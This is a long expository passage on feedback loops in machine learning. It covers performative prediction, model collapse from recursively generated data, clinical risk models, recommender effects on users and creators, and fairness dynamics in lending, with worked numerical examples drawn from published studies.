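Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The proof compares two possible models. If their parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. This changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much again. A loss that curves steeply resists such a push, so the next pair of models differ by at most 1/γ times the change in slope. One trip round the loop therefore gives:

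distance from the stable point after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before

The stable point is the model that retraining leaves unchanged. The loop gain is at most εβ/γ. If β is 2, γ is 1 and the sensitivity ε is 0.4, the gain is at most 0.8, so an error of 10 units falls to 1.1 or less in ten rounds.

Retraining may still converge above the limit, since Perdomo and colleagues show only that some systems above it do not. The guarantee also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats. The loss of a large neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover many of the recommenders now in use. For those, it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for showing that retraining is safe.

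Hard thresholds can also keep retraining from settling. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, because a tiny change in the prediction across one half reverses the outcome. A lender's cut-off affects a large population more smoothly, since a small change in the model usually moves only a few people across it.

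Retraining can converge and still widen the gap between groups. Consider another example, with two groups of equal size and a model that predicts loan default, where the predictions partly influence who defaults. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default without feedback, and that each group's true rate rises or falls by a quarter of the amount by which its prediction is above or below 50%. The first model predicts 70% and 30%. Its predictions push the rates to 75% and 25%, the next model learns those rates, and so on. Because the loop gain is 0.25, retraining soon settles, at 76.7% and 23.3%. The gap in defaults has then grown from 40 percentage points to 53, but checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because the predictions are exactly right for each group.

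In this example, the model with the lowest average loss differs from the stable one. It predicts 90% and 10%, which drives the true rates to 80% and 20%, where outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who accounted for feedback but cared only about accuracy would widen the gap even more.

Retraining on more than the latest round can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using the last two rounds raises the limit for guaranteed convergence, on a similar measure of feedback, by about 15%. The guarantee covers at least as many systems with up to five rounds as with one, but fewer with more than five. Using more than five may still work well in practice, even though the proof guarantees less.

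### When people respond slowly

In the theorem, D(θ) depends only on the model now in use, but people's debts, habits and tastes take time to change. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj let the next round of data depend on both the model and the current state of the population. They found conditions under which retraining still converges, including when developers wait between updates.

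A simple case shows what slowness does. Suppose that in each round people move only a fraction a of the way towards their full response, and that developers then retrain on the new data. If g is the gain when people respond fully, an error shrinks or grows each round by the factor:

1 − a(1 − g)

The table starts with an error of 10 units and compares an immediate response with one in which people move 10% of the way each round.

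| Response | Rounds | Error if g = 0.8 | Error if g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 10 | 1.1 | 16.3 |
| 10% of the way each round | 10 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| 10% of the way each round | 100 | 1.3 | 16.5 |

With a slow response, it takes about ten times as long to tell a runaway loop from a stable one, but the slowness does not make a runaway loop stable when g is positive. With monthly retraining, the difference between the ten-month errors of 8.2 and 10.5 could easily be noise, and the two loops differ clearly only after eight years.

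When g is negative, meaning that people react against the prediction, a gradual response can stabilise the loop. With a gain of −1.2 and an immediate response, the error changes sign and grows each round. If people move only halfway each round, the error is multiplied by −0.1 each time and almost vanishes. The rent-support office in the first section had a different kind of delay, because its records arrived late. Gradual and late responses can have opposite effects, so a modeller has to find out which kind is present.

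### Models trained on generated data

Generative models, which produce text or images, can also end up training on their own output as it spreads across the web. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on output from the one before. In their main experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Quality fell from one generation to the next, and rare kinds of content disappeared first, an effect they called model collapse.

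The effect of that assumption is clear in a very small model, one that estimates a single average. Suppose real measurements have a standard deviation σ of 10, and the first model takes the average of n = 100 of them. Its typical error is 10/√100, or 1. It then generates 100 new values around its own estimate, with the same spread. The second model averages those, so it inherits the first model's error and adds a new sampling error of the same typical size. Independent errors add through their variances, so after t models:

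variance of the error, replacing data = t × σ²/n

Nothing corrects the estimate towards the truth. Each round of retraining carries over the previous error in full, which is a loop gain of exactly 1, and adds a new error.

Now keep all the data, real and generated. The batch for model t makes up only 1/t of the total, so its sampling error moves the average by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much variance:

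variance of the error, accumulating data = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has, so the typical error stays below 1.3. The last column shows the typical error that would result from using the same amount of real data.

| Models trained | Replace each round | Accumulate | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
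| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

In stock-and-flow terms, the two cases differ only in whether the stock of training data has an outflow. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues obtained the same π²/6 limit for linear regression. They also trained sequences of language and image models, and found that quality deteriorated when new data replaced old but held up when data accumulated.

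In *Strong Model Collapse*, however, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even 1% of synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. The table shows how both groups can be right. Accumulating data keeps the error below 1.3, so the model doesn't collapse in Shumailov's sense. But 10,000 real measurements would have reduced the error to 0.1, so the generated data have contributed nothing, and an error from the first batch remains. By 2025 much of the dispute was about definitions. That year, in the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data.

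That criticism seems fair for web text, since new pages are added to the web without replacing the old ones. But the reassuring result assumes that the errors are random. Suppose that each model's output is also 1 unit too high, perhaps because people publish the outputs they like best. After 100 models, the bias is 99 units if data are replaced and about 4.2 if they accumulate. Even with accumulation, the bias keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of models. By contrast, if 10% of each round's data is new and real, old errors carry over with a gain of 0.9, and the bias settles at 9 units even when each round replaces the last.

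Keeping old data also delayed the runaway feedback in the patrol urn. But people and prices change, so a lender's or recommender's ten-year-old records may describe a population that no longer exists. Developers who use only recent data for this reason may make their own errors feed back faster.

### Patients the model has already helped

Hospitals use risk models to decide who needs extra care, and successful care changes the outcomes they record. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two cases. If a model predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, which makes the prediction self-defeating. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the death then appears to confirm the prediction.

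Retraining affects the two cases differently. Suppose 40% of a group of patients return to hospital if they get no follow-up, and 20% return if they do. The hospital offers follow-up when the predicted risk is at least 30%, and each year it retrains the model on the previous year's patients, without recording who had follow-up.

| Year | Predicted risk | Follow-up | Patients who return |
|---|---|---|---|
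| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

When follow-up works, the retrained model classifies the patients who received it as low-risk. Training on the accumulated records does not solve the problem. Predictions soon settle close to 30%, which is wrong both for patients with follow-up and for those without, and from the third year the group still gets follow-up only every other year. In the mortality case, withdrawing treatment raises the recorded death rate, so the next model recommends withdrawal with more confidence, and there is no such swing to alert anyone.

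In a 2023 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Their model predicted deaths. They assumed that doctors acted on some of its warnings and saved some of the patients, then retrained it on the altered records. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. Patients with clear danger signs had survived because of the warnings, so those signs were less strongly associated with death in the altered records.

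Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. The mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15% when the researchers trained it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. They found no updating method that worked in every case and recommended that hospitals record when a model has influenced care. Such records would let developers try to estimate patients' risk without treatment, although this gets harder if nearly every high-risk patient is treated.

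These simulations use real admissions, which makes them more realistic than the readmission example, but they still assume the feedback. Vaid and colleagues had to choose how often doctors would follow a warning and how much good it would do, and hospitals rarely know either figure in advance. The range from 9% to 39% reflects those choices and covers only one retraining, which is too few to show whether the loss would level off, continue or, as in the readmission example, reverse the following year.

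## Long-run effects of recommender systems on users and producers

Recommenders create feedback loops through their users and producers as well as through retraining. Users may come to like what a recommender shows them or leave if it serves them badly, and producers may stop producing if it brings them no audience. The table represents these effects as three stocks and lists the main loops around each.

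| Stock | Reinforcing loop | Balancing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes | People see more of what they like, and come to like it more | Tastes move less once an opinion is firm |
| Users who stay | A badly served group leaves, supplies less data and gets worse service | Newcomers keep arriving, and a smaller group has fewer people left to lose |
| Producers who keep supplying | Producers without an audience leave, their users follow, and other producers' audiences shrink | The remaining producers pick up some of the audience |

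Most published models let one or two of these stocks vary and hold the rest fixed. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the omitted feedback loops might change the result.

### Tastes that follow the recommendations

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, studied when a recommender narrows a person's interests towards the content it recommends. They call this effect preference amplification.

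In their model, the recommender describes each item by a list of numbers and the user by a matching list of weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's score, s. The recommender shows high-scoring items more often. It also turns the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, σ(s), which is 50% when the score is 0 and higher when the score is positive. The user's true probability is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

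true probability = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The drift, r(s), is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative ones. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is, and a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If an item scores 0.5, the recommender predicts that the user will like it 62% of the time, but a user with a γ of 0.5 likes it 79% of the time. The recommender then gets more likes than it predicted and raises its estimate. In a version with a single topic and a learning rate of 1, the update is:

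next score = s + γ · a(s) · r(s)

The score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the user's true probability rises above the new prediction, and the loop repeats. The balancing feedback comes from r(s), which peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then declines because people with firm opinions change them less.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles if the user starts with some preference and the items differ enough that every weight can change. Under the stricter condition that the items' features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, every nonzero score moves further from zero in each round, so the user ends up loving some items and disliking the others.

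But a system that never settles can still change very slowly. In the single-topic version, with γ still at 0.5 and a starting score of 0.1, the predicted probability rises from 52% to 78% in ten rounds, then takes about 90 more rounds to reach 90%. The loop gain is almost 1.6 for a very small preference, but the later changes are so small that a modest opposing force could stop them. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open the question of how fast amplification happens.

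The model contains no such opposing force. It defines the user's tastes as the recommender's estimate plus some drift, rather than giving them a stock of their own, so nobody gets bored or returns to an old interest. The theorem therefore shows what would happen if people drifted in this way, but it doesn't establish that they do. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the same research for general readers, describes the drift as the main assumption. Other assumptions give other results. In the model in Davidson and Ye's *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion*, initial opinions keep pulling people back, and the recommender did not worsen existing polarisation.

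Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations that began with real film and song ratings, but the drift equation generated every later reaction. In another simulation, they made 1% of a set of invented items problematic and gave the user an initial liking for them. The chance that the recommender showed such an item kept rising, even when they cut the share of problematic items to 0.1%. If the model is right, removing most of a platform's harmful content may do little for the people most drawn to that content.

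The team then tried a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose video views over a week had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, then compared the group with a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw fewer and fewer of these videos relative to the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

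This observed behaviour suggests that the platform was showing these people more of this content than was good even for engagement. It is much weaker evidence that their tastes had drifted. The growing gap between the groups is consistent with tastes drifting back, but it could also arise with fixed tastes, because people who see fewer such videos like fewer of them, which leads the recommender to show them fewer still. To test for drift, researchers would have to restore the normal scores afterwards and check whether the treated users still chose differently.

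### Users who leave and take their data with them

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a model serves one group badly and people in that group give up on it. Their equation for the number of users in group k is an ordinary stock equation:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in group k in round t, Rₖ is the average error the group experiences, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round the developers retrain the model to minimise the average error over the remaining users, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model.

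In one simple example from the paper, a service has a single setting on a scale from −1 to 1. The ideal setting is −1 for group A and 1 for group B, and a user's error is the squared distance between the service's setting and their ideal. The share of users who stay is e^(−error), and 1,000 newcomers join each group every round. The setting with the lowest average error is the average of all current users' ideals.

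If the groups are the same size, then the setting is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37% of users stay each round. Each group then holds steady at 1,582 users. The table shows what happens if group A starts with 1,500 users and group B with 1,600.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
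| 10 | 1,462 | 1,731 | 1.18 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1,317 | 2,053 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1,139 | 3,280 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

By round 30, group A's error has doubled, and the group consists almost entirely of newcomers, most of whom will leave immediately. A developer who watched only the average error and the total number of users would see both improve. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that the average error improves because the badly served group counts for less in it as the group shrinks.

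The lead grows slowly at first because the loop gain is only about 1.10, which means the lead increases by about 10% per round. If group B leads by 100 users, about 37 of that lead remains in the next round because 37% of users stay. The lead also moves the setting towards B, so more of B's users stay and fewer of A's do. This adds about 74, bringing the lead to roughly 110.

This gain is close enough to 1 that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the outcome. Suppose that in each round another 10% of the users who would have stayed leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad. The gain falls to 0.99, and the gap between the groups slowly closes. So a forecast of whether a minority will disappear from a service may depend on a turnover rate unrelated to the quality of the recommendations.

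Hashimoto and colleagues found the same kind of instability in a simulation where two groups began with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. One group became slightly larger by chance, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. Their remedy gives more weight in training to examples with large errors, and does not require knowing who belongs to which group. It kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%. However, it could also give more weight to mistaken or malicious data, which produce large errors too.

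To gather evidence from people, the team built ten autocomplete systems from tweets, varying the training method and the share of tweets in African-American English. They paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype tweets with one of the systems and asked whether they would keep using it. The remedy raised the share who said yes from 70% to 85% among workers retyping African-American English, while the share fell slightly among those retyping Standard American English.

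Hashimoto and colleagues based the link between training data and satisfaction on workers' real reactions, but they based departures on what the workers said they would do after retyping ten tweets. The researchers had also assigned each worker a dialect, which was not necessarily the worker's own. They then put the answers into the equation to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink, because running the whole process online would have cost too much.

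Actual departures are harder to interpret. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found that users with very few recent matches on a job-matching platform were much more likely to leave, but a four-week trial that gave such users more exposure was inconclusive. People who have already lost interest may get fewer matches because they are less active, so we cannot estimate the equation's retention curve from the correlation alone.

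### Producers who lose their audience

A recommender also decides who gets an audience. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, modelled a platform where both users and creators can leave for good. The rules are:

creator j stays if audience of j ≥ ā

user i stays if match with every recommended creator ≥ ē

The match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a creator's content fits the user's interests. The number ā is the smallest audience a creator will accept, and ē is the poorest match a user will accept.

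Their worked example has two creators, who each need three viewers, and six users, who each see one creator at a time. Two users like only the first creator and three like only the second, each with a match of 1 to the creator they like. The sixth user would accept either but prefers the second, with a match of 0.87 to the second creator and 0.5 to the first.

If the platform shows everyone their favourite, total engagement in the first round is 5.87. But the first creator leaves because they have only two viewers. In the next round the platform can offer those two viewers only the second creator, whose content does not interest them, so they leave as well. Engagement falls to 3.87 and stays there. If the platform instead sends the flexible user to the first creator, everyone stays and engagement is 5.5 in every round. In a one-round test, showing people their favourites would look 7% better,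 although it is 30% worse from the second round on.

Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger than in this example, and that in the worst cases a platform that shows users their favourites keeps almost none of the engagement it could have had. They also prove that finding the best long-run plan, or even coming within a fixed factor of it, is NP-hard, so a large platform would probably have to use rules of thumb. One rule that did well in their simulations was to start by finding audiences for the creators who appeal to the fewest users.

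The result depends heavily on the threshold ā. If creators needed two viewers instead of three, nobody in the example would leave, and showing people their favourites would permanently be the better policy. The paper assumes a threshold rather than estimating it from creators' behaviour. The model may also make collapse easier than it is in practice, because creators leave after one bad round and no new ones arrive. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), an overview of such models, describes versions in which creators respond to exposure accumulated over a period. Exposure is then a stock, so a creator can survive a bad month, but the harm from a change to the recommender also takes longer to appear.

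Some evidence from real platforms supports the links between creators and users. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a study by Qian and Xie of Twitch, a live-streaming site. When a star left, people both watched and streamed less in the categories closest to the star's, and smaller creators of similar content put in less effort. This counts against a strong balancing loop, in which the remaining creators would pick up the star's audience. The study does not show that the star left because of lost exposure, so it does not connect the departure to the recommender.

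Creators can also respond without leaving. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to publish, and shows that a recommender tuned only for users' satisfaction can make them less willing to publish. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, creators also move towards formats and topics known to attract engagement. Creators in Huttenlocher and colleagues' example can do neither, because each has a fixed style and either stays or leaves.

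Even a platform that plans ahead may not keep all its creators. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) treats a creator's followers as a stock and works out how a platform would direct traffic to earn the most over time. That platform sends traffic to a smaller creator only if the creator's capability is above a threshold, and even then the creator's following levels off below its natural limit. It neglects some creators because supporting them is unprofitable, whereas the losses in Huttenlocher and colleagues' example come from short-sightedness.

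### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

The models so far are small enough to analyse by hand or prove theorems about. Barlacchi and colleagues built two larger simulations that start from real purchase and listening records and retrain standard recommenders every simulated month. The first is in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), and the second is in a February 2026 study of diversity in shopping and music.

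| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amazon purchases | Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening |
| Users | 2,191 | 1,021 on Amazon, 366 on Last.fm |
| Items | 1,561 product categories | 1,448 items on Amazon, 9,254 artists on Last.fm |
| Algorithms | 7 | 8 |
| Adoption rates | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% | 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% |
| Simulated time | 24 months | 24 months |
| Training data | The latest few months | Everything so far, then after a year the latest 12 months plus the initial data |
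| Runs of each version | 3 | 5 |

The adoption rate is the probability that a user chooses an item from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise, the user chooses from a personal set of candidates, of which 40% are generally popular items, 40% are items the user has often chosen before and 20% are new to the user. The simulations use the real records to set which users are active each day and how many items they choose. They then simulate which items those users choose, using an assumed rule for unaided choices.

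Both studies measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. They calculate it for each user to measure individual diversity and for all users together to measure collective diversity.

In the 2025 study, users who followed more recommendations ended with more varied purchases. Between no adoption and full adoption, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% with the LightGCN algorithm and by 35% with NeuMF. Variety hardly changed for the tenth of users who bought the least. Collective diversity, however, fell with most algorithms, by up to 28% with LightGCN. At full adoption, LightGCN sent almost all new purchases to the 20 most popular categories. The overlap between different users' purchases rose by 110% with LightGCN but fell by 33% with NeuMF. NeuMF also predicted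 purchases most accurately, so in this simulation a platform could keep its users different from one another without losing accuracy.

The 2026 study found a similar pattern in music when it compared adoption rates at the end of the two years. With every algorithm, the more listeners followed recommendations, the more varied their individual listening was. On Amazon, individual variety differed little between adoption rates, and with some algorithms it was slightly lower at medium rates. Collective concentration there rose steeply with adoption under some algorithms. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 at no adoption and 0.95 at full adoption.

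Within each simulation, however, individual diversity fell month by month in both datasets and at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain illusory.

Following one run over time shows whether people's consumption is narrowing. To measure how much of that narrowing the recommender causes, that run must be compared with one without recommendations, where the adoption rate is zero. Diversity fell in that run too. After two years of the music simulation, users who followed recommendations had more varied consumption than users who ignored them. Although the static comparison misses the fall over time, it is therefore the better guide to the recommender's effect within this model.

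The fall without recommendations probably comes in part from the rule for unaided choices. Under this rule, users often choose items they have chosen before and are drawn more to popular ones, which creates reinforcing loops. Some of the fall may also come from the measure, since the Gini coefficient covers each user's accumulated history. Suppose a shopper always buys coffee half the time and divides the rest evenly among four other products. After two coffees and one each of two other products, the coefficient is 0.17. After four coffees and one each of all four other products, it is 0.30, though the shopper's habits have not changed.

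A longer run can also have the opposite effect. In a simulation of social networks, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) found that with one recommender, the share of creators who gained visibility rose from 29% to 66.5% as the run got longer. The recommender favoured only a few creators at any moment, but which ones it favoured changed over time. A forecast of diversity should therefore specify the period it covers and whether it counts all consumption since the start or only recent consumption.

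The two studies by Barlacchi and colleagues also differ on the size of the effect on Amazon. In the 2025 study, full adoption made individual purchases clearly more varied with every algorithm, whereas in the 2026 study the change was mild. The studies used different samples of users, different algorithms and different amounts of past data for retraining, and they did not test which of these differences mattered. This is a reason not to use either set of percentages as a forecast, even for Amazon.

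The concentration of demand across all users seems less sensitive to how people choose. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach used a much simpler rule, in which every user picks one of 30 recommended items at random in each round. They retrained eight personalised algorithms for about 50 rounds on film, music and shopping data, and nearly all the algorithms concentrated demand on fewer items. Reordering the recommendations to favour less popular items reduced this bias on a dense set of film ratings, and the benefit lasted, but only when the adjustment was strong. On a sparse set of shopping data, reordering often did little.

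When a recommender concentrates users' choices on popular items, waiting to correct it may make the concentration permanent. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, simulated users who replace their oldest choice with a new one in each round. The simulation started from film ratings with a Gini coefficient of 0.67. A recommender that favoured popular films raised the coefficient to 0.88, and one that favoured obscure films lowered it to 0.31. But switching from the first recommender to the second only partly undid the concentration. By then, some films had no recorded viewers left. The algorithm needed viewing records to recommend a film, and films gained viewers only through recommendations, so their stock of viewers stayed at zero.

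Zeng and colleagues also studied real records from Netflix, Amazon and the film site MovieLens, and found that popularity did become more unequal over time. These records show what people actually chose, but there is no version of these sites without a recommender to compare them with. Advertising, word of mouth or a change in the catalogue could also have caused the increase in inequality.

Producers and users cannot leave in any of these retraining simulations. In the 2026 study's Amazon example, raising adoption of the SpectralCF recommender from 20% to 80% cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%, but the outlets stayed on sale. A real manufacturer might have stopped selling them, and customers who wanted its products might have shopped elsewhere. The simulated customers could not, because each had to buy the same number of items each day as the corresponding real customer, however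 poor the choice became.

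## Long-run effects of allocation systems on the people they rank

An applicant who doesn't get a loan, a training place or extra medical care may have no alternative, whereas someone who dislikes a recommendation can usually choose something else. Going without can also lower the applicant's score the next time they apply. This population loop can turn a very small difference between applicants into a large one.

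Suppose two job seekers score 51 and 50, and an agency has one training place a year, which always goes to the higher scorer. Training adds 2 points, and a tenth of any lead wears off each year. The lead grows from 1 point to about 13 in ten years and eventually levels off at 20. A starting lead of 0.1 points also grows to about 13 in ten years and levels off at 20. The final gap therefore depends on the agency's rule and the value of the training, and hardly at all on the initial lead. If the agency held a lottery for the place each year, the initial lead would fade on average.

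Real scores are noisy, so the stronger candidate sometimes loses. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies how chance and network effects create gaps between groups. When neither group has an advantage, the gaps that chance produces are temporary. When one group has a very small advantage, the gap can persist in the long run. A gap in one year's figures could come from either process, and parity in one year does not mean the gap has closed permanently.

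### What a loan does to a credit score

The best-known model of this loop covers a single round of lending. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. For someone with score x, whose chance of repaying is ρ(x), the expected change is:

Δ(x) = 75 · ρ(x) − 150 · (1 − ρ(x))

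This is positive only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. The change in a group's average score adds up the changes for everyone who gets a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people that the bank lends to. A refusal leaves the score unchanged.

The bank has a higher break-even point than its borrowers. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a chance between 67% and 80% would raise their scores on average if they got loans, but the bank would lose money on them. Lending to more people in a group therefore raises the group's average score until the added borrowers have less than a 67% chance of repaying, and lowers it after that.

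In this example, a smaller group makes up 18% of the population. In that group, 10% of people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20% have a 70% chance and 70% have a 50% chance. In the larger group, 60% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. A bank that only wants profit lends to 10% of the smaller group and 60% of the larger one. If a rule makes it lend to both groups at the same rate, the most profitable rate is 60%, because the larger group brings in most of the money. The table shows how the smaller group's average score changes. The last column differs only in assuming that a refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points.

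| Share of the smaller group with loans | Average change if refusal costs nothing | Average change if refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (most profitable) | +5.25 | −39.75 |
| 30% | +6.75 | −28.25 |
| 48% | 0 | −26 |
| 60% (equal rates) | −4.5 | −24.5 |

In the middle column, the rule meant to help the smaller group lowers its average score. Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the fairness rules they tried lowered that average.

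They also tried a rule called equality of opportunity, under which the bank lends to the same share of each group's members who would repay. On the real scores, this rule changed the Black group's average score about as much as maximizing profit alone did. But they show that neither fairness rule is always better. In the invented group above, equality of opportunity would result in a lending rate of about 69% and lower the average score by nearly 8 points, a worse outcome than under equal lending rates.

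The last column comes from a change that Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) made in some of the simulations in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. The change reverses the ranking, so that lending to 60% of the group does the least damage. The 60% rate does less damage than the 30% rate once a refusal deducts more than 37.5 points, which is the expected loss for a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying.

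Which column is closer to the truth depends on how much a denial lowers an applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a denied application may lower the score, but by little compared with a default. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairSense* that rejected applicants may try other lenders, and that each credit check lowers the score further. Even so, a drop of 50 points seems high for the score alone. It may be more reasonable if the score stands for a household's finances in general, since someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose their job. The direction of the policy advice depends on the size of this drop, and neither lending paper estimates it from data.

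The bank may also have the repayment chances wrong. If the people it rates at 50% really have a 70% chance, lending to 60% of the smaller group raises that group's average by 9 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a bank that underestimates a group's repayment chances lends it too little, which widens the range of cases in which a fairness rule helps.

### Applicants who come back

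A model with only one round of lending leaves out the main reason a lender might take a chance on somebody, which is that a good borrower returns. Suppose a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of five in six. A first loan to someone at that level earns nothing on average. If the borrower repays and their chance of repaying rises to 93%, a second loan earns on average about 0.58 of the profit on a repaid loan. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Since the lender makes the second loan only if the first is repaid, the first is worth about 0.48 of that profit.

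Valdrighi and colleagues used this effect to ask whether a fairer lender could also be a richer one. Their lender minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. In one version, unfairness is the rejection rate of the group rejected more often. The lender chooses its policy based on today's applicants, and the same applicants then return with changed scores. The credit scores came from the same source as Liu's, and applicants gained 75 points for repaying, lost 150 for defaulting and lost 50 for being refused. Under these assumptions, for every weight below about 0.19, a fairer policy left both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off, and at least one of them better off. At a weight of about 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants to get a loan had dropped from about 655 to 580, while the minimum for white applicants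 had not changed.

This depended on how the lender pursued fairness. When unfairness meant the difference between the two groups' rejection rates, the lender could also reduce it by rejecting more white applicants. Because white applicants were the majority, the lost business outweighed the gain, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

One of their simulations gives another reason not to monitor accuracy alone. Scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. Lending to more Black applicants made them less likely to repay on average, yet the lender's accuracy improved because borrowers who defaulted ended up with scores so low that the lender could correctly refuse them the next time.

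In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) ran a similar lending model for many rounds using Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for building simple simulations of the long-run effects of automated decisions. They compared a lender that only maximises profit with one that follows equality of opportunity. Over the whole run, the equal-opportunity lender made considerably more loans to the group with lower initial credit scores. But more of those borrowers defaulted, and the gap in scores between the groups ended up wider than under the profit-maximising lender. Whether the rule helped the disadvantaged group therefore depends on whether one measures loans or credit scores.

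In the one-round experiment on real scores, equality of opportunity had looked about as good for Black borrowers as profit-seeking. The two studies differ in more than their time horizon, so that may not be the only reason their results differ. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the passing of time alone can cause a lender that satisfies equality of opportunity in every round to violate it over the whole period. The table gives an invented two-year example.

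| | Group A: would repay | Group A: get loans | Group B: would repay | Group B: get loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Both years | 200 | 130 (65%) | 120 | 66 (55%) |

Group B does worse overall because most of its good applicants came in the year when the lender was stricter, but an auditor who checked each year separately would find nothing wrong.

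The time horizon also matters for policies designed for the long run. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), such policies eventually brought two groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan close together, but the chances differed widely in the first 20 steps. That means less than two years of unequal treatment if a step is one month, but a century if a step is the life of a five-year loan. Simulations of this kind often don't specify how long a step is, although the moral and political case for a policy can depend on it.

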